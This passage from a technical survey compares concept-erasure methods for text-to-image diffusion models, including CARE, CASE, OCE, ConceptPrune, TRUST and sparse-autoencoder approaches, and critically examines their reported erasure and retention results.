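All of these edits would be easier if each concept used its own part of the value pathway. Bae, Jo and colleagues looked for such parts in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Each attention head multiplies a token embedding by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, which writes the result into the image activations. They combined the two matrices and split the product by singular value decomposition:

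W_OV = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Component i measures how far the embedding points along uᵢ, multiplies that by the strength σᵢ, and writes the result along vᵢ. To find the components for Van Gogh, they compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged each prompt's token embeddings into one vector and scored each component by

σᵢ × (uᵢ · embedding with the concept − uᵢ · embedding without it)

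They then ranked the components of all heads together by the size of this score.

Removing the top 15% to 20% of components eliminated the concept from the example images for Stable Diffusion 2.1, while removing more than 30% could damage image quality. Generating images with only the selected components active produced brushwork and texture without a scene for painters, but whole human figures with their surroundings for nudity. Style is evidently easier to separate from subject matter than nudity is from the human body.

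To compare concepts, Bae and colleagues selected the top 10% of components for each and measured how much the sets overlapped. Most overlaps were fairly low, with a noticeable one between Van Gogh and Monet. They conclude that each concept mainly uses its own components, but low overlap doesn't establish this, because two random sets of 10% would share only about 5% of their combined members. At the 20% used for erasure, even two unrelated concepts would share a fifth of their selected components by chance. The components within a head are at right angles to each other, but this isn't evidence of separate concepts either, because singular value decomposition produces right angles for any matrix.

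The erasure test covered only nudity, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, detected nudity fell from 25.0% to 4.2%, compared with 8.1% for UCE. On adversarial prompts, it fell from 97.9% to 41.1%, while UCE reduced it to 22.1%. Bae and colleagues tested unrelated content with 1,000 ordinary captions and found a trade-off comparable to that of other methods. They did not measure the effect on related concepts, for example by generating images in Monet's style after removing Van Gogh's components, which would have tested the overlap directly.

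### CARE: removing only what the neighbors lack

AdaVD's subtraction in value space takes a simpler route. As *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) explains, it works separately at each token position, using the target's value vector from the same position. CARE, which Upman and colleagues designed to spare the visual structure that a target shares with its neighbors, replaces the target's value vector t with

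d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep, usually six. The inverse shrinks t along directions in which the kept concepts have large components. A large γ makes d point the same way as t, so the subtraction reduces to AdaVD's.

CARE's direction d has the same form as UCE's. With equal weights, UCE's cᵀN⁻¹ points in the same direction as the inverse of the kept concepts' matrix times c, because including the target in N changes only the vector's length. CARE applies this direction to values during generation, whereas UCE applies it to embeddings through the weights. CARE therefore shares UCE's weakness. If donkey is the only kept concept, γ is 0.2 and the method's gate is fully open, CARE removes a component of length 0.22 from donkey instead of 0.80. But it removes almost all of zebra, which is not a kept concept and happens to lie along d.

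The table shows results for five single erasures. Target scores measure how well the image matches the prompt, and the last two columns use Fréchet distance to measure how much images of one kept concept changed. Lower is better for all of these scores.

| Erased | Target: original / AdaVD / CARE | Concept to keep | Change: AdaVD | Change: CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | 30.77 / 20.67 / 18.42 | Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |
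| Marilyn Monroe | 27.70 / 19.87 / 17.73 | Tom Cruise | 9.33 | 4.53 |
| Melania Trump | 29.80 / 23.28 / 21.90 | Anne Hathaway | 6.52 | 6.85 |
| Van Gogh | 29.21 / 24.87 / 23.63 | Monet | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Snoopy | 28.51 / 20.28 / 19.42 | A legislator | 6.07 | 5.32 |

CARE usually removed the target more completely and changed other concepts less. Upman and colleagues call Bruce Lee a separable concept and Melania Trump an entangled one. These labels seem to describe how well the erasure worked rather than explain the result.

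The last row doesn't fit well with their explanation of the damage. Erasing Snoopy with AdaVD changed images of a legislator slightly more than images of Mickey Mouse (distances of 6.07 and 5.72), although a legislator shares no cartoon structure with Snoopy. Distances for different subjects are not strictly comparable, but shared structure is probably not the only cause. The damage was also mild. After AdaVD erased Bruce Lee, images of Tom Cruise matched his name almost as well as before, scoring 31.10 compared with 31.12 before the erasure.

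The results were sensitive to the choice of kept concepts. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, six anchors chosen to be distinct from him gave a target score of 17.19. Anchors closely related to him raised it to 22.88 and also increased the change in images of Tom Cruise from 6.53 to 9.98. Upman and colleagues attribute the weaker erasure to the method protecting part of the target when the anchors resemble it too closely. The neighbors that most need protection are therefore the ones that interfere most with the erasure. Reducing γ to 0.05 also weakened the erasure, leaving Bruce Lee almost intact at 29.99.

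### Finding the directions in activations instead of text

UCE and CARE derive their directions from text, and the directions stay fixed while the image develops. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) instead records the output of each cross-attention layer during generation. This output depends on the prompt, the unfinished image and the denoising step.

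They first compared text embeddings and activations as sources of directions. Using the same six short prompts per target, they built a subspace from each source and trained a simple classifier in each subspace to tell the target from other concepts in its category. On more varied prompts about the target, the activation-based classifier recognized the target about five times as often as the one based on text embeddings. This measures recall, which ignores false alarms, so it shows that activations cover the target better but not that they separate it better from its neighbors.

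Their method, CASE, works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on prompts for the target and for concepts to keep, with ten different starting noises and ten denoising steps each.
2. It averages each layer's output over all image positions, which gives one vector per run and step.
3. It finds the main directions of these vectors, enough to cover 95% of their variance. P_F projects onto the target's directions and P_R onto those of the kept concepts.
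4. It multiplies each layer's key and value matrices by E = I − P_F(I − P_R).

The operator E leaves everything in the kept subspace unchanged. In the horse example with donkey kept, horse still keeps 64% of its length along its original direction. If the cosine between them were 0.95, it would keep 90%. Fully protecting a close neighbor therefore leaves much of the target in place. Applying E to the value matrix makes sense because a layer's output is a weighted average of values. Moon and colleagues also apply it to the key matrix, where the reasoning is less clear because keys do not appear in that average.

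They tested nine targets: three painters' styles, three cartoon characters and three celebrities. Each cell shows how often a detector found the target, followed by how often it found nine other concepts from the same category.

| Category | Original | UCE | AdaVD | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 34.7% / 63.7% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
| Characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 3.7% / 66.7% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
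| Celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 0.0% / 60.6% | 10.2% / 60.7% |

On ordinary captions, CASE's Fréchet distance was about 13.6 in all three categories, close to the original model's 13.2.

CASE offers a reasonable balance, but AdaVD did surprisingly well on characters and celebrities, removing the target more completely than CASE and preserving neighboring concepts as well or better. Subtracting the raw target direction does much less harm here than one would expect from the geometry, probably because AdaVD's gate stays mostly closed for prompts about other concepts. However, AdaVD is weaker against adversarial prompts, which brought back erased celebrities in 41.6% of images, compared with 4.4% under CASE.

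CASE's protection of neighboring concepts depends on a list of concepts to keep, and the nine concepts tested were the nine on that list. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu without a list, the edit substantially damaged other characters. As the list grew, neighbors recovered and erasure weakened, though more slowly than with directions from text. For nudity, they had no list of comparable concepts. Detected nudity fell from 37.7% to 1.6%, but their score for concepts close to nudity in CLIP's embedding space also fell, from 0.609 to 0.402. UCE kept that score at 0.571 but left 19.6% of the nudity.

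### Rotating the outputs

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, question the idea of adding a change to the matrix. Their method, OCE, multiplies the key and value matrices by a matrix P that can only rotate or reflect:

new matrix = P W₀, where PᵀP = I

They motivate this with an experiment on the word "cat". Halving all the weights in the key and value matrices hardly changed the cat, but applying one small rotation to a whole layer turned it into something else. Rotating each column of a matrix separately ruined the image. They infer that direction carries a concept's meaning and that the angles between columns maintain general image quality. The evidence is a few images of one concept. The shared rotation would also have affected every other word, so the experiment does not show that a rotation can change "cat" alone.

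Rotation is constrained too, because it preserves the length of every output and the angle between any two. In the example, if donkey's output stays in place, horse's new output must still have a cosine of 0.8 with it. In two dimensions, the only alternative is (0.28, 0.96), the mirror image of horse's original output on donkey's other side. More dimensions allow more positions, but each concept kept in place rules some out. OCE therefore balances preservation against erasure. It protects nearby concepts individually and adds a general term computed from the tokens of 30,000 ordinary captions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an erased concept may end up between meanings instead of at the chosen replacement.

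The results are nevertheless strong. The researchers erased up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested 100 others. In each of the first two rows, the first number is how often a face detector recognized the erased celebrities, and the second is how often it recognized the others.

| | Original | UCE | MACE | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erased | 94.4% / 97.5% | 2.5% / 90.9% | 1.9% / 96.7% | 0.6% / 96.9% |
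| 100 erased | 99.2% / 97.5% | 58.7% / 76.8% | 8.0% / 91.6% | 3.4% / 94.4% |
| Ordinary captions after 100, match with prompt | 26.56 | 25.23 | 24.81 | 26.33 |

The general term mainly protects ordinary content. Without it, recognition of other celebrities after 100 erasures hardly changed and was 94.3%. The Fréchet distance on ordinary captions, however, rose from 18.3 to 22.8.

The rotation explains only part of OCE's lead. A version that matched each target to its own replacement, instead of handling all targets together as one subspace, left 7.6% of the erased celebrities and 91.4% of the others recognizable, which is close to MACE's result.

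Sun and colleagues also erased single classes from CIFAR-10, which contains some similar classes, such as automobile and truck. After OCE erased automobiles, a CLIP classifier found them in 8.8% of images and recognized the other nine classes in 99.07%. Even if every error had been in a truck image, the classifier would have recognized 91.6% of the trucks. The same calculation gives at least 88% for dogs after erasing cats and at least 86% for horses after erasing deer.

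These are among the best results for close neighbors, but they don't show that rotation works better than addition. In the same test, UCE erased automobiles more completely, with only 4.7% still recognized, and averaged 99.02% on the other classes, so at least 91.2% of trucks were still recognized. The test is also lenient because the classifier has only ten options, and a truck can lose much of its detail and still look more like a truck than like a frog or a ship.

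## ConceptPrune: removing a concept by silencing neurons

UCE and its relatives change how the UNet processes a prompt. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) looks for concepts in the feed-forward layers that follow attention. Each of these layers works on one image position at a time. Its first matrix maps the position's vector to a longer one, whose coordinates are the layer's neurons, and a second matrix W maps the result back to the original length. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers.

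### How the method chooses weights

ConceptPrune sets single entries of W to zero, so a neuron can lose its effect on some channels and keep it on others. (The paper calls these entries "weight neurons"; they are called weights here.) The method has four steps:

1. Generate images from pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", with the same starting noise, and record every neuron's activation at every denoising step.
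2. Score each weight twice, once for the prompts with the concept and once for those without it.
3. Select a weight if its score with the concept is among the top 2% for its output channel and is also higher than its score without the concept.
4. Combine the selections from the first ten of the 50 denoising steps, and set every weight selected at least once to zero.

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models:

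score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖hⱼ‖

Here hⱼ contains the activations of neuron j at all image positions for all prompts in the set, and i is the output channel. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights, whereas ConceptPrune removes the highest-scoring ones.

Both scores compared in step 3 contain the factor |Wᵢⱼ|, so the comparison only tests whether neuron j is more active with the concept than without it. An increase from 10 to 10.1 is enough. A weight that matters for almost every image can therefore pass if the target concept raises its neuron's activity even slightly.

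When the concept is an object, the prompts without it describe only the scene, such as "a garden" for "a parachute in a garden". If the target were a horse, this comparison would select weights that respond to horses, but also weights that respond to any animal in a garden.

The selected weights make up 1% to 3% of the about 50 million weights in the second matrices, and roughly 0.12% of the whole model. The cutoff in step 3 largely determines these percentages, so they don't measure how much of the network a concept occupies. In the published version, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) report trying cutoffs from 0.5% to 5% for each concept and keeping the one that best balanced erasure and retention. They also tried pruning the first feed-forward matrix and the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention, but pruning the second feed-forward matrix worked best.

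### Styles, objects and nudity

The table compares ConceptPrune with UCE. The style figures are averages over five painters, and the object figures over the ten ImageNet classes from the ESD test.

| Test | Original | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased style, match with prompt | 42.1 | 32.8 | 26.9 |
| Ordinary captions after erasing a style, match with prompt | 31.3 | 31.3 | 29.9 |
| Ordinary captions after erasing a style, Fréchet distance | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
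| Erased object, recognized | not given | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Other nine objects, recognized | not given | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Images with nudity, from 4,703 prompts | 796 | about 115 | 47 |

ConceptPrune removed styles and nudity more thoroughly than UCE, but erasing a style did more damage to ordinary images. The estimate of how much ConceptPrune damaged other objects depends on the baseline used for the original model. Gandikota and colleagues' figure of 78.2% would mean no loss. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.3% for the same ten classes in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that ConceptPrune edits, which would mean a loss of about ten points.

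Deng's team also tested ConceptPrune on nudity. They counted 148 exposed body parts, including armpits and bellies, compared with 743 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Images matched ordinary captions almost as well as before, scoring 31.04 compared with 31.34.

Pruning also makes erased concepts harder to bring back with adversarial prompts. One attack restored Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts against ConceptPrune and 94% against UCE. But the same attack restored nudity in 64.8% of attempts against ConceptPrune. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) found in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* that neurons silenced by an erasure method can become active again.

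### Do the weights serve only one concept?

Unlike causal tracing, pruning tests whether the model needs the removed weights to generate a concept, and for many concepts it evidently does. But it may also need those weights for related concepts, so Yang and colleagues chose not to remove the neurons they had linked to a concept.

The most useful measurement would be the overlap between the weights selected for two related concepts. If pruning "horse" removed 5% of the weights selected for "donkey", the model could probably still generate donkeys, but at 60% that ability would be at risk. The 2024 ConceptPrune paper doesn't report this overlap for any pair of related concepts.

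Chavhan and colleagues do report signs of overlap: when they erased the English springer spaniel, a few related dog breeds disappeared too. Their test on ten objects could not have revealed this because it included only one dog. *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, by Wang and colleagues, finds that dog breeds occupy overlapping regions of the model's activation space, which is an independent reason to expect the problem.

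An experiment on gender supports the same conclusion. To make the model draw women instead of men, Chavhan and colleagues pruned weights that were more active for prompts like "a photo of a man" than for "a photo of a woman". This time they compared the concept with a related one instead of an empty scene. Across 35 professions, pruning for either gender reversed the person's gender in 87% of cases on average, but some edits removed the person altogether. Some of the weights selected for one gender therefore seem to help draw people in general.

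ConceptPrune's evidence for disentanglement concerns style and subject matter. Pruning the weights that were more active for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" removed the style and kept the object. Pruning weights that were less active for the styled prompts removed the object and kept the style. The paper shows this only in selected images and does not address whether the weights used for Van Gogh's style are also used for Monet's.

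### Forget-It-All: counting shared weights

Deng and colleagues designed Forget-It-All to erase several concepts at once. It prunes the same feed-forward matrices as ConceptPrune. Pruning every weight selected for any of the target concepts removes many that the model needs for ordinary images, so Forget-It-All selects weights more strictly and then spares those that many of the targets share.

The new score multiplies ConceptPrune's by the absolute cosine between neuron j's activations and the output of channel i, both taken across all image positions. This lowers the score of a strong signal that has little to do with the channel's final output. For each denoising step, the method then computes

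sensitivity = max(0, average with concept − average without − standard deviation without)

A weight's response to the concept must now exceed its normal variation, so a tiny increase no longer counts. The method combines the weight's average sensitivity over all steps with the share of steps at which it ranks near the top. It then selects weights that rank high both within their output channel and across the whole layer. Deng's team calls these concept-sensitive neurons. The comparison prompts still contain only the scene, so weights that respond to animals in general can be selected too.

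Finally, the method counts how many targets selected each weight. It keeps weights selected for at least 60% of the targets, or 80% for painters' styles, and prunes the rest. The team calls the kept weights concept-agnostic.

These counts measure overlap, though only for the same ten ImageNet classes. The method selected 207,571 weights for at least one class, and 42,562 of them, or about 21%, for two or more. Most weights were specific to one class, but the overlap is far above chance, even though the classes include concepts as different as a church and a fish. With ten random sets of the same sizes, fewer than 1,000 weights would appear in more than one set. Closely related concepts probably share more, but the paper gives no counts for individual pairs.

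Concepts can share features as well as individual weights. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) finds that the sparse-autoencoder features an erasure method selects for different objects overlap substantially.

The most widely shared weights have an effect far out of proportion to their number. The next table shows Deng and colleagues' results from erasing all ten classes while sparing some of the shared weights.

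| Weights spared | Number | Erased classes still recognized | Ordinary captions, match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| Selected for 8 or more classes | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| Selected for 6 or more | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Selected for 4 or more | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

Sparing 127 weights recovered about a quarter of the loss on ordinary captions, measured against the original model's score of 31.42. So even a small overlap between two concepts can cause a lot of damage if it includes the wrong weights, and the number of shared weights would be only a rough guide to how an edit will affect a neighboring concept.

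The sparing rule is also based only on the concepts on the erasure list. If a user erases a horse, a church and a golf ball, the rule keeps weights that at least two of these share. The method still prunes a weight used for both horses and donkeys, because donkeys are not on the list. With ten dog breeds on the list, the rule would spare the weights for dogs in general. This might protect other breeds, but it could also leave the erased ones partly intact. ConceptPrune does not test either case.

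### Erasing more concepts at once

Deng and colleagues also erased five of the ten classes together and checked the other five. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the class named in the prompt.

| | Original | UCE | ConceptPrune | Forget-It-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five erased classes | 86.3% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Five other classes | 94.3% | 71.9% | 52.4% | 76.7% |

Forget-It-All preserved the other classes best of the three methods, but still lost almost 18 points on them. ConceptPrune lost 42 points, and recognition of gas pumps fell from 94.7% to 22.5%. When Chavhan and colleagues tested single erasures, the kept classes averaged 80.4%, so combining several sets of pruned weights appears to do much more harm than pruning one set.

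The team later extended the list to 50 targets. Image quality fell as the list grew, though more slowly with Forget-It-All than with the comparison methods. The team judged the results acceptable up to about 45 targets. The list included some fairly close pairs, such as horse and zebra, but the experiment measured only how well the targets were removed and how well the model handled ordinary captions. It therefore doesn't show whether the model could stop generating horses and still generate zebras. Deng and colleagues expect image quality to suffer when the number of targets reaches the hundreds.

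ConceptPrune's tests also confirm that the choice of layer matters. When ConceptPrune erased all ten classes by pruning the second feed-forward matrices, a classifier still recognized 1.9% of the images. When it pruned the value matrices of cross-attention instead, the classifier recognized 73.4%. UCE erases concepts successfully by rewriting those value matrices, so the failure probably reflects the effect of zeroing individual weights there more than where the model stores concepts.

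### TRUST: retraining a changing set of weights

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, returned to cross-attention, but retrained selected weights instead of deleting them. Their method, TRUST, generates an image of the target and uses CLIP to score how well it matches the prompt. It computes how strongly a small change in each query, key and value weight would affect that score, and updates only the weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the average.

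The selection changes after each update, so TRUST repeats it every time. One version of the training objective penalizes the number of influential weights, and another makes the model's noise prediction less sensitive to them. Both add a preservation term that trains the model to keep drawing 80 everyday concepts correctly.

Two experiments show why the team did not simply set the selected weights to zero. Zeroing the 23 selected for Van Gogh removed his style, but also damaged unrelated images, such as a realistic picture of a man. Zeroing the 14 selected for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs. So the first set was not exclusive to its concept, and the second did not contain everything the model needed to draw one. (These numbers are surprisingly small for such a cutoff, because each matrix has at least 100,000 entries. The team may have counted larger units than single weights.)

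Retraining alone did not protect neighboring concepts. When Mansi and colleagues erased "dog" without the preservation term, images of cats also got worse, while mountains and rocks looked unaffected. The evidence is four sample images, but it fits the pattern in ConceptPrune's results for dog breeds.

In the only overlap count the paper gives for related prompts, "Cat" and "Cat on a Table" shared seven selected neurons, fewer than half of those selected for "Cat". The selection therefore depends heavily on the wording, so a small overlap between "cat" and "dog" would not prove that the model represents them separately. The paper gives no figure for that pair.

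With the preservation term, the edit had little effect on how well images matched their prompts, even for everyday concepts not used in training. Mansi and colleagues trained with 40 of the 80 concepts and tested on the other 40. The match score fell from 0.310 to 0.305 for the concepts used in training and from 0.309 to 0.307 for the rest.

Erasing Van Gogh's style was less selective. In images of objects in his style, detection of the style fell from 88.3% to 18.3%, but detection of the objects also fell, from 93.3% to 81.7%. The object losses were concentrated in subjects like flowers and trees. ConceptPrune suggests that the model links these subjects to Van Gogh because he painted them so often.

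Retention remained high as the list of targets grew. After TRUST erased ten concepts, including violence, blood, guns and alcohol, a vision-language model still found the requested concept in 97.2% of images for other prompts. Erasure weakened, with 90.6% of images for the target prompts free of the erased concept. The paper reports retention only as an average across concepts, so losses could be larger for close neighbors, such as a toy gun or a glass of juice.

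## Sparse autoencoders: finding a concept is easier than removing it

Silencing a neuron often affects more than the target concept because a single neuron can carry several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons. Any one part of a picture involves only a few of these concepts, so each can have its own direction even if the directions overlap somewhat.

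Suppose a layer uses two channels to represent three concepts, with horse at (1, 0), bridge at (−0.5, 0.87) and snow at (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present, we can identify it from the two channel values. But each channel encodes more than one concept, and setting the first channel to zero would change all three.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the underlying directions. The version that Cywiński and Deja (2025) built for *SAeUron*, an erasure method for Stable Diffusion 1.5, has this form:

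z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the UNet's activation at one image position, a vector of 1,280 numbers, and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc turns x into 20,480 feature activations, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ approximates x as a sum of about 32 of the 20,480 directions. Training uses no concept labels. It minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a small term that revives features that never activate. In the two-channel example, a dictionary of three features could describe (−0.5, 0.87) as "bridge, strength 1", with the other two features at zero.

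### SAeUron: turning features against a concept

SAeUron leaves the UNet's weights alone and edits its activations while it generates an image:

1. Cywiński and Deja switched off the UNet's cross-attention blocks one at a time. They chose the block whose loss damaged objects most, and another whose loss damaged styles most.
2. They generated images from 81,600 prompts, recorded both blocks' activations at 50 denoising steps, and trained one autoencoder per block.
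3. For each concept and denoising step, they scored every feature by its share of the total feature activation on images with the concept, minus its share on images without it.
4. They selected the features with the highest scores. This gave one feature per style and, on average, 1.9 per object.
5. During generation, the encoder converts each position's activation into features. Wherever a selected feature's activation f exceeds its usual average, the method replaces it with γ × μ × f, where μ is the feature's average on images of the concept and γ is negative. The decoder then turns the features back into an activation, and the method adds back the part of the original that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild.

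Setting f to zero would remove the feature's contribution, while a negative multiplier γ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. A value of γ = −1 worked for all styles, but Cywiński and Deja tuned γ separately for each object, choosing values from −1 to −30.

The selected features respond to their concepts. Heat maps show that the butterfly features activate on the butterfly in many styles, and a simple classifier given only the selected features identifies the object accurately at most denoising steps. However, a classifier given randomly chosen features also does clearly better than chance, so a feature can help identify an object without being specific to it.

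### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. It comes with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these objects and styles, and with classifiers to recognize them. Every test prompt has the form "An image of [object] in [style] style". The benchmark gives three scores: how often the classifier no longer finds the target, how often it recognizes other concepts of the same kind, and how often it recognizes concepts of the other kind. When the erased concept is dogs, for example, the second score covers other objects, such as cats and towers, and the third covers styles.

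The table gives the three scores in that order, in percent. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the target.

| Method | Erasing styles | Erasing objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 / 81.0 / 94.0 | 92.2 / 55.8 / 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 / 60.2 / 47.7 | 94.3 / 39.4 / 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 / 90.4 / 95.1 | 86.9 / 96.4 / 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 96.8 / 98.7 / 98.1 | 84.2 / 90.1 / 76.8 |

SAeUron had the best average for styles, at 97.9%. For objects, it averaged 83.7%, well below SalUn's 94.3%, and erasing an object often spoiled the style too.

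The first score counts an erasure as successful whenever the classifier assigns the image to a different object, so an image reduced to a gray smear would usually pass. Cywiński and Deja found the reverse error under adversarial prompts, where the classifier reported erased objects that were still missing from their example images. Its labels were mostly guesses, and the CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name had risen only from 0.233 to 0.240. The benchmark's prompts also name the object every time, so its scores don't measure the leakage that SAeUron shows under indirect prompts.

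The dictionary also depends on its training images. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on 25 of the 50 styles, it erased those styles in 99.8% of cases and the other 25 in 51.0%.

### One concept spread over many features

SAeUron's training doesn't guarantee that each concept corresponds to exactly one feature. Sometimes several features each respond to part of a concept, which researchers call feature splitting. Editing the concept then requires finding and changing all of them. Nudity is an extreme case, where SAeUron suppresses 205 features.

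Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, counter splitting with labels. They start from a trained autoencoder and assign each of the 70 objects and styles to the feature with the highest score for it. They then continue training with an extra term for every concept that appears in the prompt:

−log σ(v)

where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the sigmoid function. The term shrinks as v grows, so training strengthens the link between the concept and its feature. Two further terms keep activations sparse and penalize correlations between object features and style features.

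This did concentrate concepts. For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Erasing an object now meant changing one feature, and the average multiplier moved closer to zero, from about −21 to −7. Tuning now required trying 7 settings per concept instead of 210.

On UnlearnCanvas, the average for objects rose by 9.2 points. The table uses Cassano and colleagues' measurements of SAeUron, which differ slightly from the original measurements.

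| | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Target no longer recognized | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Other objects recognized | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Styles recognized | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| Average | 82.3% | 91.5% |

SAEmnesia also performed better than SAeUron at removing several objects. After removing nine, it had an erasure score of 92.4%, compared with SAeUron's 64%. But its average retention was only 60.9%, and SAeUron's was 48.4%, so both methods had badly damaged the rest of the model's output.

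For nudity, suppressing one feature still left 47 detections of exposed body parts across the usual 4,703 prompts, compared with 18 for SAeUron and 743 for the original model. Suppressing two features reduced the count to 9, but with a multiplier of −600.

### One feature shared by several concepts

Besides being split across features, a concept can share a feature with another concept. In SAeUron, cats and dogs have the same top feature at ten denoising steps, and SAEmnesia's additional training left that number unchanged. The main term in its training objective rewards the dog feature for activating on dogs but does not specifically penalize it for activating on cats. The penalty on correlations doesn't help either, since it applies only between objects and styles.

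The selection score makes this sharing easy to miss. Suppose a feature supplies 1.5% of all activation on dogs, the same share on cats, and nothing on the other 18 objects. The score for "dog" compares dogs with the average of the 19 other objects, and cats are only one of those 19. The feature therefore scores 1.42%, barely less than the 1.5% it would score if it were active only on dogs.

However, separate features alone are not enough. Cassano and colleagues also tried other training objectives, and three of the resulting autoencoders had no overlap between the top features for cats and dogs. All three averaged lower on UnlearnCanvas than SAEmnesia, between 69% and 86%.

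SAEParate, the method introduced in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, trains the whole pattern of features to differ between concepts. It first averages an image's feature activations over all positions, giving more weight to positions that attend strongly to the concept's word. It scales the result to length 1 and calls it u. For image i and another image j of the same concept, it adds a contrastive loss:

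−log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all other images in the training batch. The loss is small when images of one concept have similar patterns and images of different concepts do not. With τ at 0.07, reducing the cosine between a cat and a dog by 0.1 divides that pair's term in the sum by about four.

SAEParate also adds a nonlinear layer to the encoder. With a linear layer instead, the method erased objects in 74.0% of cases, compared with 95.2% for the full version. Separating concepts makes the autoencoder slightly less faithful. In a smaller training run, the share of variance it failed to reconstruct rose from 17% to 22%.

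| Erasing objects | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
| Target no longer recognized | 78.8% | 95.2% |
| Other objects recognized | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Styles recognized | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | 90.0% | 95.1% |

This SAeUron average is almost eight points above the one in the *SAEmnesia* paper, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In this table, nearly all of SAEParate's gain comes from stronger erasure, and retention hardly changes.

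Retention improved much more when the target shared an attribute with the concepts to keep. One test required methods to erase combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style" but keep dogs in other styles and cartoons of other subjects. SAEParate averaged 94.5% over erasure and retention, compared with 56.9% for SAeUron and 65.7% for SalUn, the best earlier method.

Another test comes closer to the donkey problem. It erased golden retrievers and checked 13 other dog breeds.

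| Method | Golden retriever no longer recognized | Other breeds recognized |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| TRUST | 100% | 68.8% |
| SAEParate | 100% | 77.2% |

SAEParate did best, and its training needed only "erase" and "keep" labels, not a separate label for each breed. But all 13 breeds were in the "keep" group during training, so this result again shows protection for neighbors that were listed in advance. There is also no figure for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much damage remains.

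SAEParate changes the autoencoder but not the UNet. If the UNet generates cats and dogs with largely the same activations, it will still do so after the autoencoder gives each animal its own feature. Separate features do help keep the cat feature inactive in a picture of a dog, and when it is inactive, the method doesn't alter the dog. As with Semantic Surgery, good retention may therefore reflect accurate detection more than an ability to remove one concept without damaging others.

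### Steering pushes activations out of range

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind SAEmnesia, separates detection from editing and tests four autoencoders. Two come from SAeUron and SAEmnesia. The third, G-SAE, adapts another supervised design from language models, and the fourth is an unsupervised autoencoder for SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL.

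The features locate objects well. The team marked every image position where a selected feature exceeded its average activation. The marks are scattered early in denoising, but they gather around the object as the image forms. The team shows this in example images but did not score the marks against hand-drawn outlines.

Steering with a large negative multiplier can go wrong, as the two-channel example shows. If a bridge at (−0.5, 0.87) has strength 1 and the edit changes this to −20, the activation becomes (10, −17.4), which is 20 times its normal length and points halfway between horse and snow. The edit removes the bridge, but later layers receive a vector unlike anything they normally process.

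Cassano and colleagues found the same kind of shift when they compared real activations with and without steering, using the median multiplier for each method. They also used a vision-language model to check the finished images for artifacts, such as gray blobs or ghostly silhouettes.

| Autoencoder | Single values outside the normal range | Vector lengths outside the normal range | Images with artifacts |
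|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without steering, only 1% to 2% of images had artifacts. With steering, the vision-language model probably undercounted them. In a sample of 150 images, 18 people found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while the model had found them in 39.5%.

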